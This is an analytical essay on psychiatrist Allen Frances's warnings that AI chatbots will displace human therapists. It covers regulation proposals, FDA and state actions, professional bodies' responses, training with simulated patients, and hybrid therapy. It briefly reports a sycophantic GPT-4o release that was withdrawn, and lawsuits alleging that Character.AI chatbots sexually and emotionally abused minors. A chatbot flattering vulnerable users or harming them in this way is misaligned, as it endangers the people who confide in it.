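Frances calls on therapists, their associations and their training programmes to campaign together for "transparency, privacy protections and safety surveillance", and for AI to be "much better regulated". He also wants an externally enforced slowdown of AI development, which he says governments could "easily" achieve by heavily taxing the energy and water that data centres use. He does not specify an agency, test or tax rate.

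He also writes that it is "probably impossible" to regulate AI and that "no one is really trying". If that were true, campaigning would have little point. He attributes the difficulty partly to a lack of political will, since every country fears falling behind, but political will can change. Governments could also regulate products sold as therapy without controlling AI as a whole. The tax fits his purpose less well because it would make every use of AI more expensive, including useful ones, and leave the man with the porch light talking to the same chatbot.

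The same tension appears in the earlier essay where Frances first called for testing by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). He also wanted monitoring after release, but he doubted that the government had the technical skill or reach to do much about AI. The FDA was absent from his recommendations in the 2025 article but returned in his piece with Ramos, which used the approval of new drugs as its model. Frances and Ramos wanted standards for safety and efficacy, an agency to enforce them, stress tests before release, continuous monitoring with public reports of harm, and questionnaires to screen out the most vulnerable users.

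Drug approval is an imperfect model because a chatbot, unlike a pill, may change every few months after it is approved. Frances and Ramos complain that the FDA's existing optional process is so slow that chatbots are obsolete by the time they pass it. A compulsory process would have to be much faster, or approve a company's testing methods instead of each new model.

In *How Can Chatbots Be Made Safe for Psychiatric Patients* (Frances, 2025), Angel suggested that companies could adopt medical privacy standards, disclose how they balance profit against safety, and report dangerous incidents without waiting for a law. He said that retraining had reduced sycophancy by 10% to 100%, but that no method removed it completely, so the 100% figure can hardly apply to every kind of conversation. He thought that making a commercial chatbot safe and effective would take at least 100 staff and more than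 $100 million, which the largest companies could afford.

By December 2026 Frances had a list of people who should not use chatbot therapists until the chatbots became much safer. He told Webb that it included everyone with severe mental illness, chronic social isolation, addictive tendencies or dementia, as well as religious and political extremists. The list would be very hard to enforce, because few extremists would recognise themselves in it and isolated people have more reason than most to want a chatbot. Of the Vanderbilt patients whose psychosis was linked to chatbots, 61% were in their first episode, so many of them may have had no diagnosis when they began using chatbots. Frances acknowledges the problem. He wrote in the article that warnings don't stop the wrong people, and he told Webb that many children outwit the systems meant to keep them out.

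### What governments have done

Some people were already trying to regulate chatbots when Frances wrote that nobody was. His reference list includes a page where the American Psychological Association urges the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, to act on chatbots used for mental health support. In August 2025, the month his article appeared, Illinois banned the use of AI for therapeutic decisions. California then required chatbot developers to monitor conversations, according to Healthcare Dive. The Illinois ban is easier to apply to a service marketed as therapy than to a general-purpose assistant that someone confides in.

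The federal government has moved more slowly. FDA advisers discussed generative AI for mental health in November 2025. In *Is AI Therapy FDA Approved?*, written for the app maker veisund, Moen (2026) checked the agency's list of 1,614 authorised AI devices in September 2026 and found no generative AI product for a mental health condition. The FDA had cleared a prescription program for some symptoms of schizophrenia that July, but the program does not hold conversations. On 18 August the FDA (2026) had also published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI, although Moen thought the agency had done nothing in public since the advisers met. The paper asks how the agency should assess the devices' risks, evaluate them before sale and monitor them afterwards. Frances wants a regulator to answer similar questions, but the paper covers all of medicine and sets no rules.

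*How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) reports that hundreds of comments had arrived by November. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports the agency's idea of judging risk by how independently a device acts and how much harm a wrong output could do. But the Chamber also wants the FDA to exclude software that does not meet the legal definition of a medical device. That definition may matter more to Frances's concerns than the rest of the framework. He complains that companies already call many therapy chatbots wellness tools to avoid stricter privacy rules. A company could avoid testing in the same way.

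The American Medical Association has asked Congress to close that gap. It wants a law that prohibits chatbots from diagnosing or treating mental health conditions and requires FDA review of any tool that does either, regardless of its disclaimer. It also wants chatbots to detect suicidal users and direct them to help, Medical Economics reports. The association has also asked for compulsory cybersecurity and a ban on advertising to children in mental health chatbots. These are still requests, and the Trump administration has mostly avoided regulating AI to speed its adoption. A tax designed to slow AI would conflict with that policy.

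The American Psychological Association has also advised the public, in its *Health advisory AI chatbots wellness apps mental health* (2025), not to rely on generative AI chatbots or wellness apps for psychotherapy. This advice is stricter than that of Frances, who accepts such use for milder problems, but it is not binding.

### What companies have done

Companies have made some changes. In April 2025, before Frances submitted his article, OpenAI withdrew a sycophantic version of GPT-4o. *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026) cites a document that records the withdrawal and describes a training signal aimed at sycophancy. The episode suggests that sycophancy is partly the developer's choice, since a developer can adjust how much its chatbot flatters people.

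A Florida mother sued Character.AI over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, alleging that his chatbot had abused him sexually and emotionally. A judge let the case proceed without deciding whether the chatbot caused his death. Another suit accused the company of exposing an 11-year-old girl to explicit sexual content. Under this legal pressure, Character.AI promised new protections for minors, suicide-prevention messages and a larger safety team, but Frances and Ramos reported in 2025 that harmful characters were still on the site.

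In Psychiatric Times' *AI in 2025* (2025), Frances wrote that lawsuits and press coverage had begun to push companies towards better safeguards, though he still judged their standards grossly inadequate. He doubts that companies will go much further by choice. That November, Frances (2025) argued that a safe chatbot would have to be less engaging and less sycophantic, and would therefore attract fewer users and earn much less. If he is right, companies would lose more in revenue than the $100 million that Angel estimated for retraining, and they will accept that loss only when lawsuits or regulators make the unsafe product cost them even more.

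## What he predicts for human therapists and how the profession replied

Frances doubts that anyone will restrain AI companies, so he tells therapists to prepare for a competition they will mostly lose. He predicts that most of the healthier patients will gradually leave human therapists and that companies will sell insurers chatbot treatment for much less than a therapist charges. Few people or insurers would then pay for a human, and the profession, which is now short of practitioners, could suddenly have too many.

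That surplus is hard to reconcile with a World Health Organization estimate he cited to Webb in December 2026, that a billion people need mental health help and only a million clinicians can provide it. With a thousand people per clinician, chatbots could treat 90 percent of them and each clinician would still have a hundred potential patients. His forecast therefore depends mainly on those remaining patients being unable to pay.

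The US Bureau of Labor Statistics projects 18% more counselor jobs by 2035, according to The Professions Cloud's *Will AI Replace Therapists?* (2026). That is also only a prediction, and therapists would probably see lower fees or fewer bookings before they lost jobs. In Britain, practitioners reported a 49% rise over 12 months in the number of patients using AI for support, according to Newton's *Psychologists warn of risks as AI use for mental health rises 49%* (2026). Those patients were still seeing a practitioner, so the figure doesn't measure how many others had left.

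### What he tells therapists to do

Frances wants therapists to move into work that AI does badly. He says they should treat severe, complex or uncommon problems, see more children and older people, handle emergencies, and work in places such as hospitals and prisons. He hopes for a revival of family therapy and thinks hunger for human contact may renew interest in group therapy. Therapists could also take on patients disappointed by chatbots, correct the chatbots' errors, help train them and lead teams of AI agents.

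*Are You Qualified, ChatGPT?* offers some support for the advice about families. It examined ChatGPT's skill in systemic interventions, which treat a person's problems as part of the relationships around them. The program could learn the techniques but applied them superficially. Later models may do better, so this finding is a weak basis for planning a 30-year career.

Correcting chatbots' errors may be harder than Frances assumes. The Society for the Advancement of Psychotherapy's *Artificial Intelligence and Psychotherapy* (2026) cites a randomised trial in which physicians trained in AI literacy still tended to accept subtly wrong recommendations. A therapist reviewing a chatbot's sessions could easily make the same mistake, because a badly timed reassurance reads much like a well-timed one.

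Frances also counts more than 50 rival schools of therapy and wants them to merge their methods. He returned to this idea in *Psychotherapies Can No Longer Afford to Compete With Each Other* (Psychiatric Times, 2026), written with Deven Dees, a psychology student at the University of Texas. They argue that earlier attempts to merge failed because therapists define themselves by a theory, whereas doctors define themselves by the illnesses or patients they treat. Journals, training programmes and referrals all reward loyalty to a school, although most therapists already borrow whatever technique seems to work.

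Frances and Dees trace the case for integrating the schools of therapy to a 1936 paper by Saul Rosenzweig, who thought that the factors all therapies share, such as empathy and the expectation of getting better, matter at least as much as technique. They believe AI makes integration urgent because chatbots are good at step-by-step treatments for phobias and panic, which leaves human therapists to rely on their relationship with patients. But people also report strong alliances with chatbots, so the shared factors may not be unique to human therapists. Frances and Dees suggest using AI to pool clinicians' experience. That would not remove the rewards for loyalty to a single school, and competition from AI may not be enough to overcome them.

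Frances used to give people who asked whether to become therapists "an enthusiastic and unqualified yes". Now he is unsure, though he still thinks psychotherapy "looks desirable compared to most alternatives" because no other occupation is safe either. That comparison is little help to a student about to borrow money for a doctorate, who needs to know whether patients will be able to pay.

### Paying for severe cases and learning to treat them

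Frances does not explain who would pay therapists to treat the severely ill. These patients often need more time and have less money, so many rely on public services or on the same insurers he expects to favour cheap chatbots. Therapists can retrain at their own expense, but they would still need health services to create the posts.

The other difficulty is training, because beginners can learn to listen, ask questions and recover from a clumsy remark with patients who are unlikely to come to serious harm. If chatbots took those patients and training programmes moved away from milder disorders, as Frances recommends, beginners might have to start with suicidal patients.

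He proposes that trainees practise with patients played by AI. Simulated patients cannot be harmed by a beginner's mistakes, and they can present a wider range of problems than a trainee would meet in one clinic. *Classroom Integration of AI-Simulated Patients and Automated Feedback in Doctoral Psychotherapy Training* (Converse, Louie and colleagues, 2026) reports on first-year doctoral students in California who spoke aloud with AI patients on a platform called CARE between September 2024 and March 2025. The scenarios included situations Frances wants therapists to prepare for, such as suicide risk, self-injury, sexually inappropriate behaviour and a breakdown in the alliance.

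The 25 students in the main comparison also used Skillsetter, an established program in which an actor speaks on video and the student records a single reply. They valued CARE because it let them carry on a conversation, but 14 found its patients not realistic enough, 13 said the patients showed limited emotion, and 22 worried that AI would replace support from classmates. They rated Skillsetter, which came with instructor feedback, higher than CARE for learning from mistakes. The two did not differ significantly on immersion or building an alliance. In an earlier course, nine students found feedback from classmates more helpful than feedback from AI.

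Instructors added their own comments to CARE's, so it saved less staff time. The voice model behind the AI patients is now old, and a newer one might fix the missed pauses and flat emotion that students complained about. However, the study recorded students' opinions of the practice and did not test whether it made them better therapists. It also compared AI patients with actors and classmates, not with the real, mildly ill patients whom trainees would lose under Frances's plan. Simulation looks useful for rehearsing emergencies, but nobody has shown that it can replace a first year of ordinary cases.

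### Are therapists complacent?

Frances calls therapists and their associations "curiously complacent" and blames ignorance, denial and arrogance. The best evidence on ordinary clinicians comes from a survey of 766 psychotherapy providers in 30 countries, conducted between January and March 2026. *Generative AI Adoption in Psychotherapy Practice Among Mental Health Professionals* (Blease, Hagström and colleagues, 2026) reports that 54.6% had deliberately used generative AI in their practice. Among these users, 85% had used ChatGPT and 42% had sought help with planning treatment, slightly more than had used AI for administration.

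Those figures are evidence against simple ignorance, but 81.1% of all respondents had received no professional training in AI during the previous 12 months. Only 18.1% had an employer or professional organisation that encouraged them to use it. The researchers recruited a convenience sample through professional networks and mailing lists, and more than half of the respondents worked in Germany. People interested in AI may have been more likely to respond. The question about use also covered a therapist's whole career, so someone who tried ChatGPT once counts the same as someone who uses it before every session.

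The charge of arrogance has more support. In *Generative artificial intelligence in psychotherapy* (2026), the same team analysed written comments from 354 of the clinicians. The dominant theme was that AI cannot replace the therapeutic relationship, and clinicians repeatedly wrote "AI will never replace human connection" or something close to it. Frances had mocked almost the same sentence, "no machine will ever replace me", a few months earlier.

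Blease and colleagues call this belief "a professional assumption rather than a settled empirical fact". They point out that many people report benefiting from chatbots, whatever therapists think of the relationship. Clinicians who warned of harm rarely considered that for some patients the only alternative was no help. The researchers could not tell whether the commenters were defending their patients or their own interests. The commenters rarely mentioned using AI to plan treatment, although about four in ten AI users in the survey had done so.

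Other clinicians are less dismissive. Some clinicians interviewed for *General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Use in Routine Mental Health Practice Among Australian Clinicians* thought AI could partly replace therapists in structured or educational work, and one feared that corporations would spread it without enough evidence. In the British poll that Newton describes, seven in ten of 197 practitioners worried about clients using AI for mental health support, and 88% worried about the lack of clinical oversight. These therapists do not seem complacent about patients' safety, but the poll does not show whether they feared for their own jobs.

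Professional bodies had begun to act before Frances accused them of passivity. The American Psychological Association had already appealed to the Federal Trade Commission, and its *Discussing AI use in therapy* has since advised clinicians on raising the subject with patients. Social workers have also lobbied, and Lloyd's (2026) *As AI Moves Into Therapy, Social Workers are Racing to Set Limits* credits many chapters of the National Association of Social Workers with helping to bring about state laws on AI in mental health care.

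The Society for the Advancement of Psychotherapy, a division of the American Psychological Association, moved more slowly. Its board discussed AI in October 2025, two months after the article appeared, and its president set up a work group the following year. The group published its report in September 2026 as guidance rather than association policy. In it, the group asks psychologists to reason for themselves before consulting AI, check its output and protect patients' confidentiality.

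The first of the group's six principles is that AI "augments rather than replaces humans". The Society bases this on the claim that a machine has "nothing at stake" in what happens to a patient, and adds that better technology would not change that. This may be true, but a patient could recover with help from something that has no stake in the outcome. The principles are sensible rules for psychologists who use AI, but they offer little to those whose patients have stopped coming. Frances's complaint still has force on competition for patients, though he was unfair to the people already campaigning for safeguards.

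### Replies to the article

Little criticism of the article has been published. By late December 2025, the journal's page for Frances's article had no readers' letters and was not accepting new ones. The 2026 reprint in the *Journal of Psychiatry Reform* had no comments. The most substantial response is an editorial in the *British Journal of Psychiatry* by two psychiatrists and a trainee, who describe themselves as "laggards" in adopting technology.

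They accept much of the warning. They think the question is now less whether AI will replace psychiatrists than when, and they expect AI to relieve staff shortages by making therapy more accessible and clinicians more efficient. They also welcome Frances's suggestions about family therapy and severe illness. They think psychiatrists may remain necessary for their practical wisdom, meaning their ability to judge unclear situations, tolerate doubt and admit mistakes. They leave open whether AI could acquire this too.

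Their best counterexample is radiology. In 2016 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said that medical schools should stop training radiologists because AI would replace them. AI did make image analysis more efficient, but demand for radiologists rose, particularly for work beyond reading scans. Demand for therapists could also rise if chatbots handled their notes and routine exercises, and lower costs brought more people into treatment.

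But hospitals usually buy radiology software for radiologists to use, while anyone can open a chatbot without asking a therapist. Radiology is therefore a good precedent for therapists using AI in their work, but not for patients replacing their therapists with it. The editorial also concerns psychiatrists, who prescribe drugs and treat many severe cases. A counsellor who mainly sees people with mild anxiety has less other work to rely on if those clients switch to chatbots.

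Michel Radomisli, a retired psychologist in his nineties, gave a more relaxed reply in a conversation with Frances for *Reactions to the Brave New World of Chatbots* (2026). He expects chatbots to treat many patients once they can recognise dangerous behaviour, and he expects therapists to stop resisting them, as they stopped resisting video sessions during the pandemic. He also distrusts all long-term predictions, and imagines a Stone Age sage foreseeing the steamship while everyone else is still getting used to fire. Frances, who was gloomier, said he had now read hundreds of chatbot sessions, that the best of them matched his own work with milder patients, and that safer chatbots "could replace me".

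### Dividing the work by function

Frances would leave most milder cases to chatbots and severe cases to people. In *Psychological Therapy in the Age of Large Language Models*, Cross, Titov and colleagues (2026) instead propose dividing the tasks within a treatment between the two. They expect therapists to keep three kinds of function for now. Relational functions include challenging a patient and repairing the relationship after a misunderstanding. Adaptive functions include changing the pace when treatment becomes too demanding. Accountability functions include deciding, with incomplete information, whether someone needs more urgent care.

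In exposure therapy, for example, an anxious patient gradually faces what they fear. A chatbot could explain how fear works, list steps from easiest to hardest and coach the patient through them. The therapist would look for hidden avoidance and judge whether the patient was coping or overwhelmed. The therapist would also have to decide whether the fear was reasonable, since a traumatised person in a high-crime neighbourhood may be right to avoid walking there at night.

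This fits therapy better than a division by severity. Someone with a mild phobia may need a person for the hardest ten minutes of treatment, and a severely ill patient might still benefit from an automated reminder. It also changes what trainees should learn. Cross and colleagues want them to practise timing, noticing strain in the relationship and adapting under uncertainty, but they also want therapists to keep all the traditional skills because some clients will refuse AI. Frances would instead shift training away from milder disorders.

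They base their proposal on clinical experience and theory, and present it as hypotheses for others to test. They acknowledge that many therapists do not show these skills consistently and that some clients may not need them. For simpler problems they accept partly automated care, which brings them closer to Frances. Severity is also easier for an insurer to apply, because insurers can read a diagnosis on a claim form but cannot use the form to predict when a patient will need someone to disagree with them.

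### Hybrid therapy

Three months after his warning appeared, Frances began to argue that therapists and chatbots should treat patients together. *The Hybrid Model* (Psychiatric Times, 2025), which he wrote with Dees, proposes that "neither replaces the other". The chatbot would offer knowledge, pattern recognition and help at any hour, while the therapist would supply judgment and reality testing. Frances and Dees call this much safer and more effective than either working alone, but cite no trial that compared the three approaches.

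By December 2026 Frances was telling Webb that hybrid therapy "will soon be the norm". He advises therapists to ask how often and when patients use a chatbot, what they discuss with it, what prompts them to use it and what happens afterwards. Therapist and patient can then write instructions for the chatbot. A therapist might tell it to encourage an anxious patient to make a dreaded phone call and to stop offering reassurance after the first reply.

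Frances expects patients to drive the change because many already consult chatbots between sessions, often in secret. A European therapy platform's survey of 300 therapists supports him. In *Clients are supplementing therapy with AI*, Balick (2026) reports that 72% of them had heard at least one client talk about using AI for mental health, up from 65% a year earlier. Balick gives the share of AI-using clients who had not told their therapist as 60% in one place and implies 40% in another, but both figures are large.

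Therapists may accept the arrangement more readily than Frances's talk of arrogance suggests. Kuang, Pope and Zhang (2026) interviewed American psychotherapists for *Psychotherapists' Trust, Distrust, and Generative AI Practices in Psychotherapy* and found them open to clients using AI if the client was active in therapy and the therapist could oversee it. The therapists feared that an unsupervised chatbot would become an emotional crutch by sparing clients the discomfort through which people change.

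Frances has broadened his advice on training accordingly. His *Psychiatric Times* author page lists columns from March and April 2026 on adapting psychiatric training to chatbots and on the competence clinicians need to work with them. Guilford is to publish his book on the subject, *The Clinician's Survival Guide to the Chatbot Revolution*.

Frances's hybrid therapy proposal extends his original warning more than it revises it. In the 2025 article, he already told therapists to work with AI or lose their jobs to it, and he still expects chatbots to be the first choice for most people with milder problems. His advice has changed more, from giving up most of those patients to sharing some of them. But he also says people with severe mental illness should not use chatbot therapists until the chatbots are much safer. So for now, the patients best suited to hybrid therapy are largely the ones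 he expects to leave for chatbots, and it can become the norm only if enough of them keep paying for a human therapist as well.
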